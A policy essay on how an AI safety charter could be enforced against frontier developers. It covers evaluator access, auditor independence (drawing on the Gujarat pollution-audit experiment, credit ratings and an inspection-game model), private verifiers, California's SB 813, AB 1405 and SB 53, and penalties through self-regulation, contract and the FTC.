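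Under the terms of OpenAI's pilot, Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, NPR reports. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and the rule may well help protect secrets. But an employee without that approval who wants to report a manager would have to accept that the company will hear about it first. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

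A charter could give every employee a confidential line to the enforcer and void any agreement that forbids using it. It could also borrow Braithwaite's idea of making it a crime for the head of internal inspection to stay silent when overruled. Such a duty would help an employee who fears seeming disloyal, because staying silent would also be risky.

### Secrets, security and dangerous findings

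Developers' first reason for limiting access is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A company observer in the room would make private interviews impossible. The ban would protect secrets better, but if it covered whole organisations it would prevent comparisons like METR's study of four developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company has insisted on such a ban for METR as a whole. Separate teams, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, would address much of the concern.

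Details of how OpenAI trained the main model in the July incident are commercially valuable, but they could also help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Protecting such details from rivals is a good reason to keep them out of a public report, but not to withhold them from an enforcer bound to confidentiality.

Security is a more serious objection, because an enforcer with access to every leading model would attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May another group probed its systems, possibly in search of access to frontier models. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which confines information to a small internal group. On-site review reduces the risk further, because the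 data and the model stay in the developer's building. But the evaluators then have to work there, often on the developer's laptops, where test questions are harder to keep secret. They could write their tests elsewhere and bring in only what they need for each session.

Disclosing the findings can be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would help someone make one, and details of an unpatched flaw in a developer's safeguards would help an attacker. Staff with security clearance can examine such material, and evaluators can delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw. An enforcer deciding whether a developer broke the charter rarely needs to publish the dangerous part. It can report that the model scored 60 against a threshold of 50, and that the developer released it without the required tests, without revealing how to make a weapon.

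## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the referee

Suppose an outside assessor has all the records on the developer's finished model, and they show that the developer ran the biological-weapons test twice. The model scored 52 on one run and 47 on the other, against a threshold of 50. A strict assessor would say that one score above the threshold triggers the extra two months of testing. A lenient assessor would average the two scores, get 49.5 and find no breach. Both readings are defensible, so an assessor could choose the lenient one without lying. If the developer chose and paid the assessor, and can choose another next year, the assessor has a reason to do so.

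In the earlier calculation, this lowers e, the chance that the enforcer acts on what it knows. It can also lower p, because an assessor who would rather not find a breach may not look hard.

### How dependence works without a bribe

The most familiar pressure is repeat business. An assessor that earns $2 million from each annual audit and hopes for five more has $10 million at stake when it writes an unwelcome finding, and it knows this without any threat from the developer.

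An unpaid evaluator still needs access. The unpaid METR and Redwood investigators, for example, could work at OpenAI only because the company invited them. An evaluator that studies unreleased models has perhaps half a dozen companies to ask, so if it offends one, it could lose access to a large share of the models it studies. Developers might also want to hire the people best able to assess them, and an evaluator who hopes for a job offer has a reason to seem accommodating even if nobody has mentioned one.

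Many assessors are small, which puts them at risk of direct financial dependence on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press. Philanthropy can replace some of the developers' money. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, set up the non-profit to promote independent audits. Its donors included several foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of AI developers. Although some donors have ties to the industry, an employee's donation gives the employer no obvious influence over what AVERI writes.

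A developer can also benefit from honest disagreement between assessors. Suppose five honest, equally strict assessors each have an independent 20% chance of passing a borderline model. If someone else picks the assessor, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all five in turn and keep the refusals secret, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

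### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these pressures comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an audit every year, and most of those discussed here chose and paid a private firm to do it. The state pollution board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

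Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. Their sample was all 473 factories in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to hire private auditors. They left 240 under the ordinary system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one with four parts:

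- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which visits the colleges would check.
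- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of factories under the ordinary system. This let the researchers compare the pollution auditors reported with the pollution factories actually released in both groups.

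| Measure | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Audit readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more narrow passes than the back-checks found.

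Some firms audited factories under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where they didn't depend on the factory, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new scheme. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors closely involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The experiment shows that changing the incentives can remove much of the bias, though it doesn't refute that argument.

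Factories also responded to the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the ordinary system. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average fall also partly reflects extremely high readings at a few factories under the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

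The way the board punished factories probably explains this pattern. It warned factories of closure or cut off their power and water in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore mostly put pressure on the heaviest polluters, which already had reason to fear the board. Likewise, an honest referee would do little about minor breaches of an AI charter if the enforcer punished only severe ones.

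The experiment can't separate the effects of the random auditor, the flat fee and the back-checks, because every factory under the new system got all three together. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and reported pollution then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. But nobody randomised that change, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have moved. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, since auditors at factories under the ordinary system became more accurate after a recent back-check. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other, because without checks auditors could keep a generous fee without auditing properly, and without random assignment they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even if they were checked.

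Two features of the experiment limit what an AI enforcer can learn from the result. The money in the central pool was raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test a pool that the factories paid for. The auditors were also measuring things like oxygen demand in waste water, which a second team can check by repeating the measurement. Nobody can check in that way whether a developer's argument about catastrophic risk is convincing.

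### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Credit rating agencies have worked under the opposite arrangement, in which the company or bank selling a debt chooses and pays the agency that grades it. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, treats their record as a warning for AI. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate them. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies kept their government certification throughout. They also had no financial reason to be strict, because a strict agency would lose customers at once, while any penalty for lax ratings would come years later and be too small to threaten the firm.

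Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give the story some statistical support. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that handled the business, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could see the risk, so a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the agencies at random.

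Duflo and colleagues read recent American history as showing that even very concentrated audit markets don't keep reporting reliable without oversight. They do accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, where a few well-known auditors might be expected to guard their reputations.

### Why a larger fine can't replace a willing referee

The earlier calculation used a fixed chance of detection. In practice a referee decides how hard to look, a choice game theorists model with the inspection game. The developer either complies or breaches, and the referee either inspects or doesn't. As before, G is what the developer gains from a breach and S is what it loses if caught. The referee loses c by inspecting and gains b by catching a breach, in pay, reputation or professional satisfaction. We assume b is greater than c and S is greater than G.

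Neither side can settle on one course. If the developer never breached, inspections would find nothing and the referee would stop making them, and then the developer could safely breach. If the developer always breached, the referee would always inspect, and then the developer would do better to comply. In equilibrium, both therefore have to be unpredictable. Let v be the chance of a breach and q the chance of an inspection. The referee's expected gain from inspecting is

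v × b − c,

and its gain from staying at home is zero. It will mix the two only if they are equally good, which requires

v = c/b.

The developer's expected gain from a breach is G − q × S, and its gain from complying is zero. It will choose randomly between breaching and complying only if these gains are equal, so q = G/S.

The penalty S affects only the inspection rate. A larger penalty makes the developer more cautious at first, but the referee then finds fewer breaches and inspects less, so the breach rate returns to c/b. The table gives an example with invented numbers, holding G at $500 million and the cost of an inspection at $2 million.

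| Case | b | S | Breach rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $10m | $1bn | 20% | 50% |
| Penalty raised fivefold | $10m | $5bn | 20% | 10% |
| Catching a breach loses the referee $6m of future work | $4m | $1bn | 50% | 50% |
| Catching a breach loses the referee $9m of future work | $1m | $1bn | 100% | 0% |

With the starting values, half of the breaches go undetected, or 10% of all releases. The larger penalty raises the undetected share to nine in ten, or 18% of releases. In the last row, b is below c, so the referee never inspects and the developer always breaches.

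The result depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's payoffs but chooses without seeing what the other does, and each release is a separate game. An inspection always reveals any breach, and the enforcer always punishes it. The referee gets no share of the fine and loses nothing if it misses a breach. If the referee did earn a share, b would rise with S and larger fines would reduce breaches after all. A referee also has more reason to inspect if its reputation suffers when somebody else uncovers the breach.

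The most important assumption is that the referee can't commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it could announce a rate and everyone believed it, then with S at $5 billion, any rate above 10% would make the developer comply, and the size of the penalty would matter again. Gujarat's public 20% back-check rate was such a promise. But once developers comply, each inspection costs the referee money and finds nothing, so the referee has a growing reason to skip some. Somebody else has to hold it to the announced rate, for instance by giving it a budget that it can spend only on inspections.

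### The argument over private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed regulatory markets, in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that a government licenses. The government sets the outcome, such as that a model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, and the regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it. One might rely on expert testers and another on automated monitoring. The government watches the results and can withdraw a licence.

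Closely related proposals call these private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Dean Ball has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that agencies have limited expertise, that rules go out of date quickly, and that competition will keep private verifiers current. Under Fathom's version, developers opt in and get partial protection from lawsuits in return. Scholl points out that it omits the power to impose meaningful penalties on clients, which Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic had given private regulators in their 2023 version. An IVO without that power can refuse a certificate, but doing so cuts off its own income.

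Fathom describes IVOs as crash-testing AI products. It says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that independent verification "is not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word". A charter's enforcer also needs that audit, because a model could pass the crash test even if its developer had skipped tests the charter required.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, objects that developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs, which gives the IVOs a financial incentive that can conflict with high standards. It makes the same criticism of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Requiring developers to hire an IVO improves on a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't stop them from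 looking for the most lenient IVO.

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approves a dangerous model can lose its own money, whereas a lenient auditor mostly gains customers. This improves incentives, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion and the policy covers $5 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $95 billion. Developers would also shop for cheap insurance. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't yet price catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted third party to evaluate it, and that independent verification would make such a market possible. If so, insurance can't fully replace independent assessors, because insurers would need them too.

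The effect of competition on assessors depends largely on whether anyone can check the quality of their work. Gujarat's board could learn within weeks that an auditor's readings were wrong. A government that licenses AI verifiers may not find out which ones are lax until a rare disaster happens, and until then the lax ones look quicker and cheaper. Licence conditions could partly solve this by requiring repeat tests, so that the government doesn't have to wait for a disaster to find out.

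In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute defends laboratories' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. The case for that freedom is respectable, because AI evaluation is a young field and officials writing licence conditions today might exclude the method that works best in two years. They might also favour established firms that have impressive paperwork but know little about AI. But licensing auditors is separate from choosing them, so a charter could let unlicensed specialists work for the enforcer and still forbid the developer from picking them.

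Developers may be less opposed to this than expected. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, in its Advanced AI Framework, accepts that self-assessment is not enough. Anthropic proposes building a supply of independent evaluators through standards, licensing and pooled funding, with safeguards against developers choosing whichever auditor is most lenient.

### When a public body should do the work

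A government can also test the models itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing arrangements in nine industry cases, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. It distinguishes auditors appointed by public authorities, who have a reason to do good work so that they are chosen again, from auditors selected by the company they audit, who have a reason to be lenient.

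Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries dominated by a few companies, and where failure would be severe, the risk was uncertain, compliance was expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. All of these conditions, except perhaps the expense of verification, apply fairly strongly to biological-weapons tests on leading AI models. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that involve examining a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance and security audits and ordinary question-and-answer testing.

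Different people can also write an audit's method, collect the evidence and judge it. In nuclear cybersecurity, the companies' own staff help collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. Under an AI charter, embedded evaluators could likewise gather test results and records, while a public official who will never need the developer's business decides whether figures of 52 and 47 amount to a breach.

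This comparison shows what governments do, but Stein and colleagues say it doesn't measure how well each arrangement works. They also estimate that public auditing in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, though they describe their figures as rough first approximations.

### What the state laws require of auditors

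California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. LawAI's essay says the bill failed and describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. The enacted law, as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces it, has no such protection. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but the audit can't settle the case.

The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for designating them and the procedure for suspending or removing them. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the party it assesses. That party may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but no part of the payment may depend on the result. A designated IVO must report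 every year on changes to its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence.

The ban on result-based fees would stop a developer from paying $2 million for a pass and nothing for a failure, but the developer could still pay $2 million for a failure and hire someone else the next year. "Reasonable market rates" is also a weak standard by itself, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the readings.

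SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as compliance with state law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted definition covers only controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. An audit against a private charter would therefore fall outside the definition unless state law also required the charter's controls. SB 53 may do so for the largest developers, because it makes them follow their published frameworks.

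A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency will publish a registry through which people can report misconduct. It can investigate a complaint, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Licensed accountants can qualify for exemptions from some of these rules because the accountancy board already regulates them.

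Auditors also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the enacted rule, an auditor could give a company a favourable report and ask it for a job days later, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prohibited this.

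Illinois has its own law on advanced models, SB 315. The Washington Examiner groups Illinois with California and New York as states that make developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. These duties give an auditor written commitments to check, but they don't settle who should choose the auditor. LawAI reports that Connecticut has gone further with independent verification organizations (IVOs). Its 2026 law lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five of them in a pilot, and their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

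Both California laws leave it to the developer to choose and pay the auditor, as does the White House Accord, which requires an external auditor. They mainly deal with incompetent auditors and obvious conflicts of interest. A competent auditor with no obvious conflict could still want the developer to hire it again.

### Comparing the remedies

The table sets out five ways of making a referee less dependent, along with the most likely way round each.

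| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot | Shopping for a lenient assessor; rewards for repeat business | The developer influences who is eligible for the draw |
| Pooled fees | Fear of losing one developer's payments | Developers jointly shrink the pool or threaten to leave it |
| Fixed terms | Fear of early dismissal; hope of renewal | The developer chooses a more lenient successor |
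| Bans on other business and jobs | Hope of consulting contracts or a later job | Informal promises that take effect when the ban ends |
| Re-audits | Careless or slanted findings | The second assessor depends on the same developer |

Assignment by lot is harder in AI than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms were available each year. If only three organisations can competently test a leading model, and one already works for the developer, only two are left to draw from. An assessor also needs months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. For such complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A charter could draw an assessor by lot for a three-year term, which would keep most of the assessor's independence and give it more time to use what it has learned.

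Pooled fees need a rule about when developers can withdraw. Suppose six developers each pay $5 million a year into a common fund. If any of them can leave after an unwelcome finding, one such finding could cost the fund a sixth of its income. Contributions should therefore be fixed several years ahead and remain due during a dispute. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critique of Hassabis's proposed body, goes further and proposes paying the examiner with public money, so that "the examiner does not draw his salary from the examined." It also calls for the body to have engineers with the necessary skills on its own staff. These changes would end the body's dependence on developers but make it dependent on politicians, who can also cut its budget after an unwelcome finding.

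Fixed terms alone have a poor record. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory didn't prevent false reports, because the factory still picked the next auditor. Three former SEC chairmen backed compulsory rotation of company auditors at the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out of the Act. A single non-renewable term would remove the assessor's hope of reappointment, provided that the developer doesn't choose the successor and that only an outsider can dismiss the assessor early, and only for stated misconduct.

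American law restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to companies they assess. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a firm from helping to build a developer's safeguards and then ruling on whether they meet the charter. Goodfire's analysis for OpenAI's researchers, for example, may be valuable safety work, but Goodfire shouldn't also judge OpenAI's compliance. Bans on later employment would do more harm because the field is small. Many good researchers would refuse a two-year post as an assessor if it shut them out of the leading laboratories for two years afterward. A twelve-month ban, as in the early drafts of AB 1405, is probably a reasonable compromise.

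Re-audits may work better for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can test a stored copy of the same model. An enforcer could rerun a fifth of all tests and pay assessors partly by how closely the reruns matched their results. That would reward accurate measurement, although it wouldn't help much with judgement. For a case like the two test scores, the enforcer could give the same file to a second assessor who doesn't know the first one's decision. A disagreement would mean either that one assessor was lenient or that the charter doesn't say how to combine two scores, which would require a clearer rule.

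If I had to leave one of these out, I would drop the fixed term, since assignment by lot already achieves most of the same purpose. The threat of replacement is the hardest part to copy from Gujarat. Scholl observes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and AI has fewer competent assessors than accounting does. If an agency struck one off, it might find nobody to finish that assessor's audits. The Fortune essay predicts that a legal requirement for verification would draw engineers and auditors into the field, which would help in time. Until then, a public body with its own testers would make the threat more believable, because it could take over the work.

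## What gives the charter force: penalties, law and membership

An independent referee can rule that the developer broke the charter by releasing its model without the extra tests. But the ruling does little more than embarrass the developer unless somebody has the power to impose a penalty. Most AI safety commitments have so far relied on embarrassment.

### Promises without a penalty

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights from theft and sharing information about risks. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments or a penalty for breaking them.

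*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording the companies signed. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, counting only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

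The average company scored 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, while Apple scored 13.3%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this area, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports. The next weakest was rewards for outsiders who find flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

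Every company published what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since publishing capabilities also advertises the product. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably when doing so also helped them sell their products.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The study also has no comparison group of companies that signed nothing, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

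A study of the American chemical industry does have such a group. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public turned against the whole industry. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts in this way. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, ten principles and six codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes required each company to have a waste-reduction programme but let it decide how much to reduce. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

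In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the difference was not significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

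Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully advertise a large improvement under Responsible Care even though non-members had done at least as well. Companies that emitted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders who can't measure each company's performance give all members the same credit. A careless AI developer could gain the reputation of its more careful rivals by signing a common charter.

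The study is limited because it measured emissions but not accidents, and because members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would have made them look worse at the start. Responsible Care also changed afterwards. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes later versions with compulsory compliance and audits. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance.

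### The nuclear industry's peer pressure

The best case for peer pressure is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years, and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting. A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face other chief executives who know about it and could suffer from the next accident.

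Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Serious problems at American plants did become rarer, but the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO can't claim all the credit for the improvement.

Peer pressure also had strong support from outside the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, can fine a plant or shut it down, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

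INPO had much more influence over the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left.

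Insurance added a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the electricity companies own together, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also gives each company a financial stake in how well the others run their plants. If an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner can owe more than $150 million per reactor.

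AI developers lack most of this. They compete for the same customers. Most electricity companies in INPO's early years had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so they lost little by helping each other. No federal agency can close a careless AI laboratory as the NRC can close a nuclear plant, and no shared insurer charges it higher premiums. A serious accident at one developer could still hurt the others by bringing stricter laws, but the others might also gain its customers. An AI version of INPO would probably need a regulator and a shared insurance scheme before its members' disapproval mattered as much as it does at INPO.

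### Expulsion and contract

A private body can expel a member that breaks its rules. The other members, or a board they elect, decide whether to do so, which is a problem in a body as small as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it opened with only its three founding companies, two of them would decide whether to expel the third. Both compete with the accused developer, so it could plausibly claim that they wanted to damage a rival. They might also be lenient because they expect to need leniency themselves later.

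Expulsion from such a body may do the developer very little harm. It would lose access to shared research and the right to call itself a member, but it could keep selling its model. The enforcer would lose a third of its members and any right to inspect the expelled company. Expulsion might even help a developer that wants to release its model early, because it would end the duty to wait.

Membership becomes worth keeping if others insist on it. Banks could refuse to buy models from non-members, insurers could charge them more, and governments could exclude them from contracts. But such pressure makes expelling a member riskier for the enforcer under American competition law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985, in a case about a buying cooperative for stationery shops, that expulsion is not automatically illegal. It is more likely to be illegal if the group has market power or controls something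 that companies need in order to compete. The enforcer's legal risk therefore tends to grow as expulsion does more harm to the developer. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its own members, and give this as one reason the chemical association had so little control. Government supervision, or a law that authorises the penalties, would reduce the problem.

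A contract can bind the developer more firmly. If the developer signs an agreement with the enforcer to run two months of extra tests whenever a model crosses the threshold, and then releases such a model early, the enforcer can sue. In general, only the parties and anyone they clearly meant to give that right can sue, so an injured member of the public couldn't rely on the agreement unless it gave them that right.

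A large award would be hard to enforce. The parties can fix a sum in advance, but American courts enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from the breach, and strike it down if its purpose is to punish. The enforcer loses almost nothing when a developer skips a test, so a court could strike down a clause requiring the developer to pay it $1 billion, even though the public might lose much more.

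Instead of seeking damages, the enforcer could ask a court to order the developer to keep its promise. Such an order would be more useful because it could stop the release, but the enforcer would have to learn of the plan in time and persuade a judge quickly. The contract could help by requiring a week's notice before each release and by giving an arbitrator the power to decide within that week.

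ICANN, the domain-name organisation, shows how a contract can work when the enforcer controls something scarce. Companies that sell names in the main generic domains, such as .com, need ICANN's accreditation, which ICANN can suspend or terminate if they breach their contract. An AI enforcer controls nothing comparable, but cloud companies and chip suppliers do, and they could make compliance with the charter a condition of service. Because several of them also build leading models, they would need to apply the same condition to their own laboratories.

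### Broken promises to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without a law specific to AI. If a developer tells customers that it always completes certain tests before release, and then skips them, the FTC could argue that the statement misled them about something that mattered to their choice. Only the FTC can bring a case under the law against such practices, so customers and rivals can complain but can't make it act.

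A first FTC case usually costs a company little money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot use its injunction power to recover money for consumers, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement that breaks no specific rule. It normally obtains an order, often for 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the deception. Breaking the order can cost a little over $50,000 per violation, which can add up to an enormous sum if the company has millions of users.

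In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the resulting order. The threat of a penalty that large would make most developers wait two months for a test, but Facebook's came more than seven years after the first settlement.

A charter could bring the second stage forward only if the developer already had an order against it. The developer can also limit its exposure by making vague promises or changing them before it acts. The FTC has sometimes objected to late changes. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. That argument would be harder to use against a developer that weakened its safety rules for a model before anyone had bought it.

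Political control affects whether the FTC acts. President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That December, the agency cited the administration's plan to promote AI when it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. FTC orders are a weak basis for a charter meant to last through several governments, because the agency can cancel them when policy changes.

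### State laws that bind a developer to its own framework

California's SB 53 comes closer to enforcing a charter, because it makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers of the most computing-intensive models if they and their affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer in the opening example would break state law if its framework required two more months of tests and it released the model without them.

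Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. If early release earns the developer about $8.3 million a day, as in the earlier illustration, it makes $1 million in under three hours. The text doesn't specify whether releasing a model 60 days early counts as one violation or 60, but even $60 million would be far less than a $500 million gain.

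The law also helps an enforcer by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It protects whistleblowers who report a breach to the Attorney General, even if the breach has not yet hurt anyone.

This law can also make a common charter enforceable. Each framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer writes the charter's tests into its framework, skipping them becomes a violation that the state can punish. The developer can later remove the tests, provided that it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days.

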